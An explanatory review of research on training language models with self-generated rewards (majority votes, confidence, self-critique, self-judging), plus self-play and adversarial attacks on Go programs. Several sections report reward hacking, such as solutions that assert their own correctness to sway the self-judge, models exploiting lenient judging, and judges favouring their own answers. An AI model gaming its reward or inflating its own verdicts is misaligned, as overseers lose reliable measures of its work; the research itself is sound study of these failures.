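To isolate sharpening, He and colleagues picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 rounds, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's main answer (the one it gives by picking the most probable token at each step) changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22 runs, the model became surer of an answer that was already right or already wrong.

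The result mostly depended on whether the solution with the highest reward was right. In the two runs that corrected a mistake, that solution was usually right, even though the model's main answer was wrong at first. In the run that introduced a mistake, the highest-reward solution alternated between right and wrong.

Training on one problem could still help with another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. All six copies learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. These were the same two problems that the model had learned to solve when trained on them directly. They may have been unusually easy to learn, so the result doesn't show how often such transfer happens.

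The next experiment varied the number of training problems. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so runs with smaller sets repeated each problem more often.

| Problems in the set | Average times each came up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
| 2,048 | 9 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
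| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |

Runs with 32 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 failed with all three random seeds. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set adjusts the model's answers to particular problems, while training on a large one changes its behaviour generally. In support of this, the model's probabilities moved about twice as far from their original values with 512 problems as with 32.

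A simpler mechanism may contribute. When all the answers to a question agree, they receive the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves each with zero and the model learns nothing from that question. With 32 problems, the model's answers soon agreed on every problem, so training had nearly stopped. A large set continues to provide questions on which the answers differ.

This helps explain why TTRL worked in its original experiments. Most of its test sets were small, and although MATH-500 has 500 problems, the model was trained on each only ten times. He et al. also trained a model on just the 40 problems of AMC 2023. It remained stable and improved on AMC and AIME 2024, whereas training on DAPO-17k led to the usual rise and fall.

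### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Some models last much longer than others under majority-vote training. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that developers had already trained on worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

He and colleagues therefore proposed using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with gold rewards. They defined collapse as the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 from training with gold rewards. The number of steps predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which measures how often at least one of 256 answers is right. In principle, the training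 used to find the collapse point needs no answer key, though measuring reward accuracy does require one.

Testing all seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse took 662 steps and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them on gold rewards. Three of the models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. Because the two groups are so far apart, the results show that the method can separate weak candidates from strong ones, but provide little evidence about whether it can rank models of similar quality.

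### Comparing the updates directly

Wilson and colleagues asked whether majority-vote and gold rewards change a model's parameters in the same direction. They saved the gradient of every sampled answer, which let them use the same answers to calculate the update under any reward. They compared updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

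Even two gold updates don't point in exactly the same direction if they are calculated from different questions, because each question adds its own noise. So Wilson and colleagues split the questions in half and measured the cosine between the majority-vote update from one half and the gold update from the other. As a benchmark, they used the cosine between the two halves' gold updates. To remove the remaining noise, they divided the cosine between the vote and gold updates by the geometric mean of two others, the cosine between the two halves' gold updates and the cosine between their vote updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives 0.834 ÷ √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00.

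| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Vote against gold, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On all five models, the expected majority-vote update was indistinguishable in direction from the gold update. The estimated cosine between the two updates can exceed 1, even though a true cosine can't. The comparison leaves out questions without a gold signal.

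The other questions in a batch usually outweighed a wrong label on any one question. In one batch of 256 questions, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that were useful for the comparison. For 82% of these 76, the combined update should still have made right answers more likely, because the other questions pushed toward right answers about ten times as strongly as the question's own wrong label pushed against them.

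Wilson and colleagues then introduced errors into gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either by reversing rewards at random or by reversing those of the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers. The table gives the cosine between each resulting update and the gold update after removing noise.

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
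| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

As the theory predicts, errors that shared a direction did far more damage than equally frequent unrelated ones. The update kept its direction with 20% random errors. When length determined the errors, the update turned about 73 degrees away from the gold direction at a 20% error rate and pointed slightly against it at 30%.

Confidence rewards are more vulnerable to this problem than votes. Intuitor's cosine with gold ranged from 0.99 on one set of Qwen3-4B-Base answers to 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Response length accounted for most of that difference, since controlling for it raised the 0.54 to 0.96. But on the two Llama models, the cosine was below 0.8 even with length controlled.

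### Similar updates, different results

Gold rewards produced a better model than majority-vote rewards, although the updates pointed in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions in the same order, one with each type of reward. After 20 steps, maj@64 on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote rewards and to 0.845 with gold rewards. The difference was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with gold rewards.

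Majority-vote training thus produced about 90% of the gain from training on gold labels when measured on single answers, but only about a quarter of the gain on majority answers. This fits the theoretical prediction that it would mostly help a model give its majority answer more consistently. But it also corrected some majority answers. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, 13 of 66 wrong majority answers became right, while 3 of 68 right ones became wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from training on other questions.

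The gap is hard to explain by noise within a batch, because doubling the number of questions per step from 256 to 512 did not close it. Errors that gradually accumulated across updates, as described earlier, may have contributed.

He et al. and Wilson et al. agree that majority votes can match gold rewards early on and that training on one question can help with another, but they explain the early success differently. He et al. attribute it to the model's initial confidence happening to match correctness, and expect a collapse once that match breaks down. Wilson et al. attribute it to errors cancelling across questions, and expect votes to keep working as long as the errors remain unrelated.

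The two experiments cover different stages of training. By step 20, Wilson and colleagues had trained their model on 5,120 questions, less than a third of one pass through DAPO-17k. In the other study, training under the most stable settings collapsed after about 64,000 questions. The shorter run therefore gives no evidence that voting would have avoided a later collapse. The model's entropy in that run rose sharply after step 15, a sign that the model was already changing.

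Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Wilson et al. estimated that Qwen3-1.7B-Base needs about 43 questions per batch before the direction shared by gold gradients outweighs the noise from individual questions. He et al. used the same model with 64 questions per step in most experiments and 32 in the test of dataset size, so errors had less chance to cancel. When they updated the model after every question, it collapsed within 20 steps. They attribute the collapse to rewards going out of date as the model changes, but smaller batches would also cancel fewer errors.

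The dataset test is harder to reconcile with the view that errors cancel. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, and warn that errors may accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same ones. But the model remained stable when trained on 32 problems 600 times each, and failed when trained on 16,384 problems about once each. Researchers could settle the question by measuring whether errors begin to share a direction shortly before a collapse. If they do, the collapse would be consistent with both the theory of shared errors and the rise and fall.

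It is also unclear how these results apply to larger models. The main runs in the two studies used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and a pair of Llama-based models showed the same pattern. But in figures that Wilson and colleagues collected from the original Intuitor experiments, Intuitor trailed gold rewards on the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and was slightly ahead on those with 7 and 14 billion.

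### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness, so a higher test score after self-training does not show that the reward identified right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

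Random rewards should have no effect on average, since they raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it. One explanation for the gains is *clipping*, a rule that limits how much an update can change the probability of each token. Clipping can make the increases and decreases unequal, which strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the effect depends on the starting model and the prompt. If a prompt already leads the model to do something useful, some random updates will reinforce it.

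Another explanation is that the model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of working them out. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on a test the model had not seen in training, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But it also cites work that found gains from random rewards in other model families and argued that clipping is too weak to explain them, so the cause remains unsettled.

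He et al. also found that scores can rise without a good training signal. They selected 32 problems on which the model strongly favoured a wrong answer and trained it on majority votes. After the first 100 steps, every majority-vote label was wrong, yet accuracy still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The model may have learned a useful format or a more careful way of working while it became more certain of wrong answers to the training problems.

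This weakens some of the most impressive results for TTRL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 37 points on MATH-500, but the model also benefits from random rewards and had probably seen the test. The 15-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is smaller but better evidence, because random rewards did little for Llama models and the related base model could reconstruct few of the problems. Zhao and colleagues also ran a control for Intuitor, in which the model trained on random rewards collapsed while the copy trained on self-certainty improved. The gradient measurements avoid the problem because they compare updates with an answer key instead of relying on a test score.

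A convincing experiment would train copies of the same model with rewards based on correct answers, self-generated rewards or random rewards, then test them on questions written after the model's original training. If self-generated rewards clearly improved performance more than random ones in several model families, the models' existing habits and remembered answers would be much less likely to explain the result.

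### Code and open-ended writing

Majority voting is hard to use for programming because two programs can do the same thing with different text. Confidence rewards don't need to compare programs. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four confidence rewards on LiveCodeBench and found the same pattern as in mathematics. Models improved early as they became less uncertain, but longer training risked reinforcing wrong solutions. Intuitor's good results on code are compatible with this, since the version trained on programming problems was trained for only 50 steps.

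The study suggests mixing self-generated rewards with occasional correct answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) makes a similar recommendation, after finding that models trained on their own agreement at first kept up with models trained with rewards based on correct answers, but later began to optimise consistency instead of correctness. It also proposes stopping early or introducing problems in a planned order. Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but it requires checking at least a few answers against an outside source, because the model's own reward continues to rise after accuracy starts to fall.

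Another approach is to take the reward from somewhere other than the model's current answers. *Co-rewarding* does this with a second version of each question and with a reward kept separate from the model in training, and reports more stable results. But separation alone is not enough. Intuitor's frozen scorer was easy to exploit. When Wilson and colleagues took majority labels from the frozen original model, the update in the gold direction was only 63% of its full size, compared with 98% for labels from the current model, even though the frozen model's labels were almost as accurate.

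In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained a model with rewards from a second model of a different family. The reward is higher when the second model assigns higher probability to each successive token of the first model's response. This works for open-ended requests, which have no single answer to vote on. They trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the trained models' responses to 805 prompts with those of the untrained versions.

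The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of these comparisons, counting ties as half. With 805 prompts, chance could explain any result within about 3.5 points of 50%, including those of both models that had already learned to follow instructions (52.5% and 53.3%). Gorbett and Shirazi compared several sources of reward for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions.

| Source of reward | Win rate against the untrained model |
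|---|---|
| Second model with random parameters | 55.8% |
| Low entropy of the model's own probabilities | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B as its own second model | 63.0% |
| Best model from another family | 70.0% |

Even a second model with no knowledge produced some improvement, so part of the gain did not depend on the second model's ability to judge quality. A capable model from another family produced a much larger improvement, and stronger models generally worked better. This makes sense because the second model has knowledge that the first lacks, so the first is partly learning from it. The first may also learn the second's mistakes, since the reward measures whether a response is what the second model would predict, not whether it is true. The judges' preferences don't directly test correctness either.

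## Training language models on their own critiques and verdicts

Self-critique requires a model to look for mistakes, which rewards for agreement and confidence do not. Developers use it in three ways. The model can criticise an answer and rewrite it, without any change to its parameters. It can judge its own answers so that a training program reinforces the ones it approves. Or the program can reward the model for judging accurately, which requires accurate judgements from another source.

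### Revising an answer

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some earlier successes had depended on feedback based on the correct answers. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, reports in its summary of this research that revision can also replace right answers with wrong ones.

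Suppose a model starts with accuracy a, fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)·f − a·b

A model that is right 80% of the time will raise its score by revising only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Stav and colleagues tested revision without outside feedback in five recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table gives averages across the five models, as percentages of all questions.

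| Test | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability puzzles | 18.1 | 0.6 | 17.5 |
| BBEH, open answers | 10.7 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 9.6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 |

A satisfiability puzzle asks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the list. Across BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, models gained more on tasks whose answers two other models had rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

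The gain on Humanity's Last Exam may have little to do with finding mistakes. Four of the five models started with accuracies between 9.5% and 16.5%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so changing answers at random could raise their scores. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with sampling more answers using the same amount of computation, so extra computation may explain some of the other gains.

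Strong models have less to gain from revising their answers. On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, a Gemini Pro model fixed a quarter of its wrong answers and made only 3.5% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy rose by one point because it was already right 84% of the time. Models can also revise too readily. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

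Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, often check an answer without being asked. In *First Try Matters* (2025), more than 90% of such checks in eight models confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a mistake. Many of the checks followed correct answers, so these figures don't measure how well the models fix mistakes. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) gives more direct evidence. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

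### Training on approved answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a model scores several of its own responses, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how training a model on its own verdicts can go wrong. Qwen3-4B answered each grade-school maths problem in GSM8K four times and judged each answer without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%.

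After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. The table's last column combines the acceptance rates with the model's accuracy.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96% | 65% | 28% |
| After training | 96% | 91% | 21% |
| After training, but judge solves the problem separately | 97% | 1% | 96% |

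The model now accepted nearly every answer, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. The new mistakes also misled judges from other model families. Three judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

In the last row, the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer, then accepted the answer only if it matched its own. The same model could solve 93% of these problems when it reasoned, so it had the knowledge to reject the mistakes. Hiding the answer wasn't necessary, because on a smaller sample where the judge could see it, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the result, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing an answer influences the judge's own calculation.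 Extra reasoning may also have helped, since in a replication with a Gemma model, the judge that solved problems separately could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

False approval can grow less when a model is usually right, because the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

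This experiment doesn't show that models can't learn from verdicts, because they learned little from any reward. Even gold rewards raised accuracy by only about three points.

### One question as the reward

A longer run with full reasoning gave a much better result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve GSM8K problems and then answer the question "Is the answer correct?" for each solution. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". The model judged its solutions with the same parameters that training was updating.

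Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of copies trained on gold rewards, and the result held on average over six runs. A frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as a judge.

Part of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in the required format. The program counted an answer only if the model put it in a LaTeX box at the end, so a correct solution in another format scored zero. The program also showed the judge the answer it had extracted from the box, and a blank there would probably have made "Yes" less likely. Rentschler and Roberts did not include a control with random rewards, which would have helped separate gains in formatting from gains in mathematics.

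With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions repeated the final answer or included the statement that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

A small number of known answers did prevent it. When the judge had the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithm may explain why so few were enough. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for one empty solution and 0.90 for another, their rewards differ by only 0.1. If it has the correct answer and gives a right solution 0.90 and a wrong one 0.001, the rewards differ by 6.8. The program did not rescale these differences, so a few checked problems could outweigh many unchecked ones.

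The wording of the question also affects what the model learns. In another experiment, the model saw the correct answer beside each problem during training and a random answer during the test. Copies trained on gold rewards, or on the question about correctness, learned to justify whatever answer they saw. A copy trained on the question of whether the solution followed logically from the problem still answered more than 80% of the test problems correctly. Grading against an answer key can't distinguish a copied answer from a derived one.

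### Checking arithmetic puzzles

He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 55 from 3, 5 and 8, a solver may have to try many combinations, but checking 5 × (8 + 3) takes two steps. They trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles. After each attempt, they prompted the model to judge whether its expression was valid and reached the target.

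Their description of the reward is ambiguous. The main text mentions a ground-truth scoring function "for reward score computation", which could mean that a program corrected the model's verdicts. However, the same section calls the model's verdict the proxy reward used during training. The appendix prints the checking prompts without mentioning the scorer, and elsewhere defines the ground-truth reward as a baseline and a measure for monitoring. Most likely, though the appendix does not state this outright, the model trained on its own verdicts, and the scorer provided the rewards for a comparison run and measured how often the verdicts were right.

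On that reading, both models learned more from the verdicts than from a confidence reward. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, when the models began to exploit their own lenient judging, then recovered and stayed above one half. Actual success rose throughout.

A share just above one half is low for such an easy check. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model also learned from only one of two checking prompts, the one that gave more detailed steps and told it not to look for a new solution. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%. He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because, they say, a procedure for checking arithmetic stays reliable as the solver improves. This holds for a calculator, but a model's verdict depends on whether it carries out the procedure correctly, which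 it often failed to do in this experiment.

### Training the checker and a check on the checker

A mathematical proof has no final number to check against an answer key, and a model that has learned to get right answers may still write invalid proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to judge proofs before training it to write them.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The checker learned to list a proof's faults and then score it, with a reward of

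1 − |checker's score − expert's score|

A checker can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. So mathematicians also scored the checker's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to do the same. They multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores, though the meta-verifier itself measured that quality.

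The proof writer started from the trained checker, but when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to approve work in which the separate checker easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. If the written analysis is otherwise sound, the total reward is as follows:

| Checker's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Total reward |
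|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure thus earns more than hiding it, but much less than fixing it.

As the writer improved, the checker needed harder examples. The program ran the checker on each new proof many times, which helps catch flaws that are easy to miss. If one check finds a flaw 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent checks finds it 97% of the time. More checks also produce more false alarms, so the program used the meta-verifier to confirm any reported flaws. Repetition doesn't help if every check misses the same kind of flaw.

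In the early stages, mathematicians scored the initial proofs and the checker's analyses, and the developers wrote the grading criteria. Automatic labels completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds, and they agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. But those labels came from models that had learned from the mathematicians' scores, so the training was never independent of human judgement.

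As measured by its own checker, the finished model could improve its proofs by repeatedly assessing and rewriting them, and the proofs it rated highest were better than its average ones. Mathematicians graded its competition papers, for which it wrote and checked many proofs per problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

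### What judges reward besides quality

A language model may favor its own answers when it acts as a judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

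Comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer avoids mistaking a deserved high self-ranking for bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the panel as a whole also ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known which judges were most accurate. Still, the models can't all have ranked themselves correctly, because the places they gave themselves average about 3.4, while the places in any ranking of eight average 4.5.

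Studies disagree about how common self-preference is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a set of health questions, while Llama models showed no strong bias. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. A judge may favour its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own poor answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from another model.

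If a model gives all of its own answers the same bonus, as with ownership bias, the bonus cancels out in self-training. But if it scores its own text higher because the style is familiar, its most typical answers may get the largest bonus. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges give higher scores to text that is less surprising to them. Training on such verdicts would then have some of the same effect as a confidence reward.

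A preference for longer answers doesn't cancel out when a model's answers to the same question are compared, because those answers differ in length. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after controlling for the question and the model that wrote the answer. Longer answers may have been more complete, but judges seem to give length more weight than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

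Explicit criteria can reduce these surface biases. In the test by Yu and colleagues described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.75 when it received written criteria.

| Misleading feature | Accuracy without criteria | Accuracy with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Formatting | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Tone | 0.50 | 0.82 |

If each example offered two answers, random guessing would score 0.50, so length and formatting had led the model to choose the worse answer most of the time. Each row is based on only 50 examples, but improvements this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

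Using five criteria made little difference to self-preference in the clinical test, where the average bias was 1.22 places with them and 1.26 without. The criteria were general, such as accuracy and completeness, and a judge can interpret these in favour of its own style. The rubric study on health questions found comparatively little bias on criteria that were easier to verify.

### Passing for a better model

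A judge's preference for its own work can be useful if the judge is better than the model being trained. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write answers that a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would mistake for its own. The stronger model estimated the probability that it had written each response, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. The stronger model never supplied answers or judged correctness.

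The table gives the student's accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Untrained | Passing for the teacher | Teacher's verdict on correctness | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Maths problems | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Python programs | 38.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 59.0% |

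One of the three runs behind the 40.6% scored zero because the student started using a format that the scoring program rejected, so that figure is weak evidence about the verdicts.

The teacher's reward depended more on correctness than on style. Making a correct answer wrong lowered the reward by more than adding an irrelevant opening line changed it. In 62% of pairs of failed programs, the teacher gave the higher reward to the one that passed more tests. Gold rewards give every failure zero, and they provided no training signal on the 74% to 93% of questions where all four of the student's answers received the same gold reward.

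As with other verdicts, the student can still satisfy the judge without passing the test. With GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, accuracy rose on three tasks but fell from 55.7% to 33.1% in mathematics. The student had started writing answers in a format that the scoring program didn't accept, and the teacher had no basis for penalizing it. Each of these results comes from a single run.

Unlike the other rewards in this section, this one came from a model that was 26 to 41 points more accurate than the student. If the student were trained to produce answers that pass for its own, it would not have a more accurate model to imitate.

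### When a verdict adds information

A verdict adds information when the judge can use something that did not go into the answer. For the satisfiability and Countdown puzzles, the judge can use a check that takes far less work than finding a solution. For proofs, the judge could use a set of criteria and the mathematicians' scores. In Zhou's experiment, only the judge had time to reason, and that advantage would mostly disappear if the answerer reasoned too.

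Tools can provide the missing information when reading an answer isn't enough to judge it. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own programs by reading them, and it accepted 45% of those that failed their tests, although running them would have exposed the failures. Choosing the program it rated highest out of 16 raised the pass rate only slightly, from 27% for a single attempt to 29%.

Having a judge solve the problem itself first helps only if the judge can solve it. When Zhou required judges to commit to their own solutions before choosing among the 16 programs, the gap between approval and actual success fell from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

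## Self-play

The rules of a board game determine who won, so a program can play both sides of millions of games and get a correct result for each one without records of human games or answers from people.

### How AlphaZero learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, starting from random play and given only the rules, reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours.

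For each position, AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to every legal move and estimates who will win. A search uses these outputs to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game. The improved network makes later searches stronger, which gives it better moves to learn from.

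The result of a game is an external check, but it only shows how a position turns out between two copies of the same player. If neither copy can attack a weak group of stones in Go effectively, the group survives and the network learns to evaluate it as safe.

A program's average score against an exact copy of itself is always 50%, however well it plays. Developers can test it against earlier versions instead, but a win only shows that the new version can beat the old one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always picks rock can learn to beat itself by switching to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one every time, but the third update returns the program to its original strategy.

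The evidence for AlphaZero's strength therefore comes from games against other programs. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it beat Stockfish at chess, Elmo at shogi and AlphaGo Zero at Go. Its skill was also specific to each game, since a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Weak players that beat a superhuman program

Some researchers expected cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors to become rare among strong Go players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) using KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see the network's parameters.

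The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues blocked this trick, a new adversary learned to lure KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games won by the ring adversary |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% |
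| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing defence, and the last is for the original program. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary plays badly, and amateurs can beat it. By the Elo formula given earlier, a score of 95.7% against KataGo would put the adversary about 540 points above it, while losses to amateurs put the adversary far below. No single rating can describe both results. KataGo's high rating still fairly summarizes its play against ordinary opponents, but does not reflect its vulnerability to the ring attack. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

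### Attempts at repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings. The original adversary never beat the repaired program, but its win rate rose to 92% after Tseng and colleagues trained it further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.

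They also spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo usually learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, but new adversaries still beat it.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
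| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped somewhat, since attackers won less often when KataGo searched deeply. But KataGo did not seem to learn a general rule about rings. The ring attacks look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to stop.

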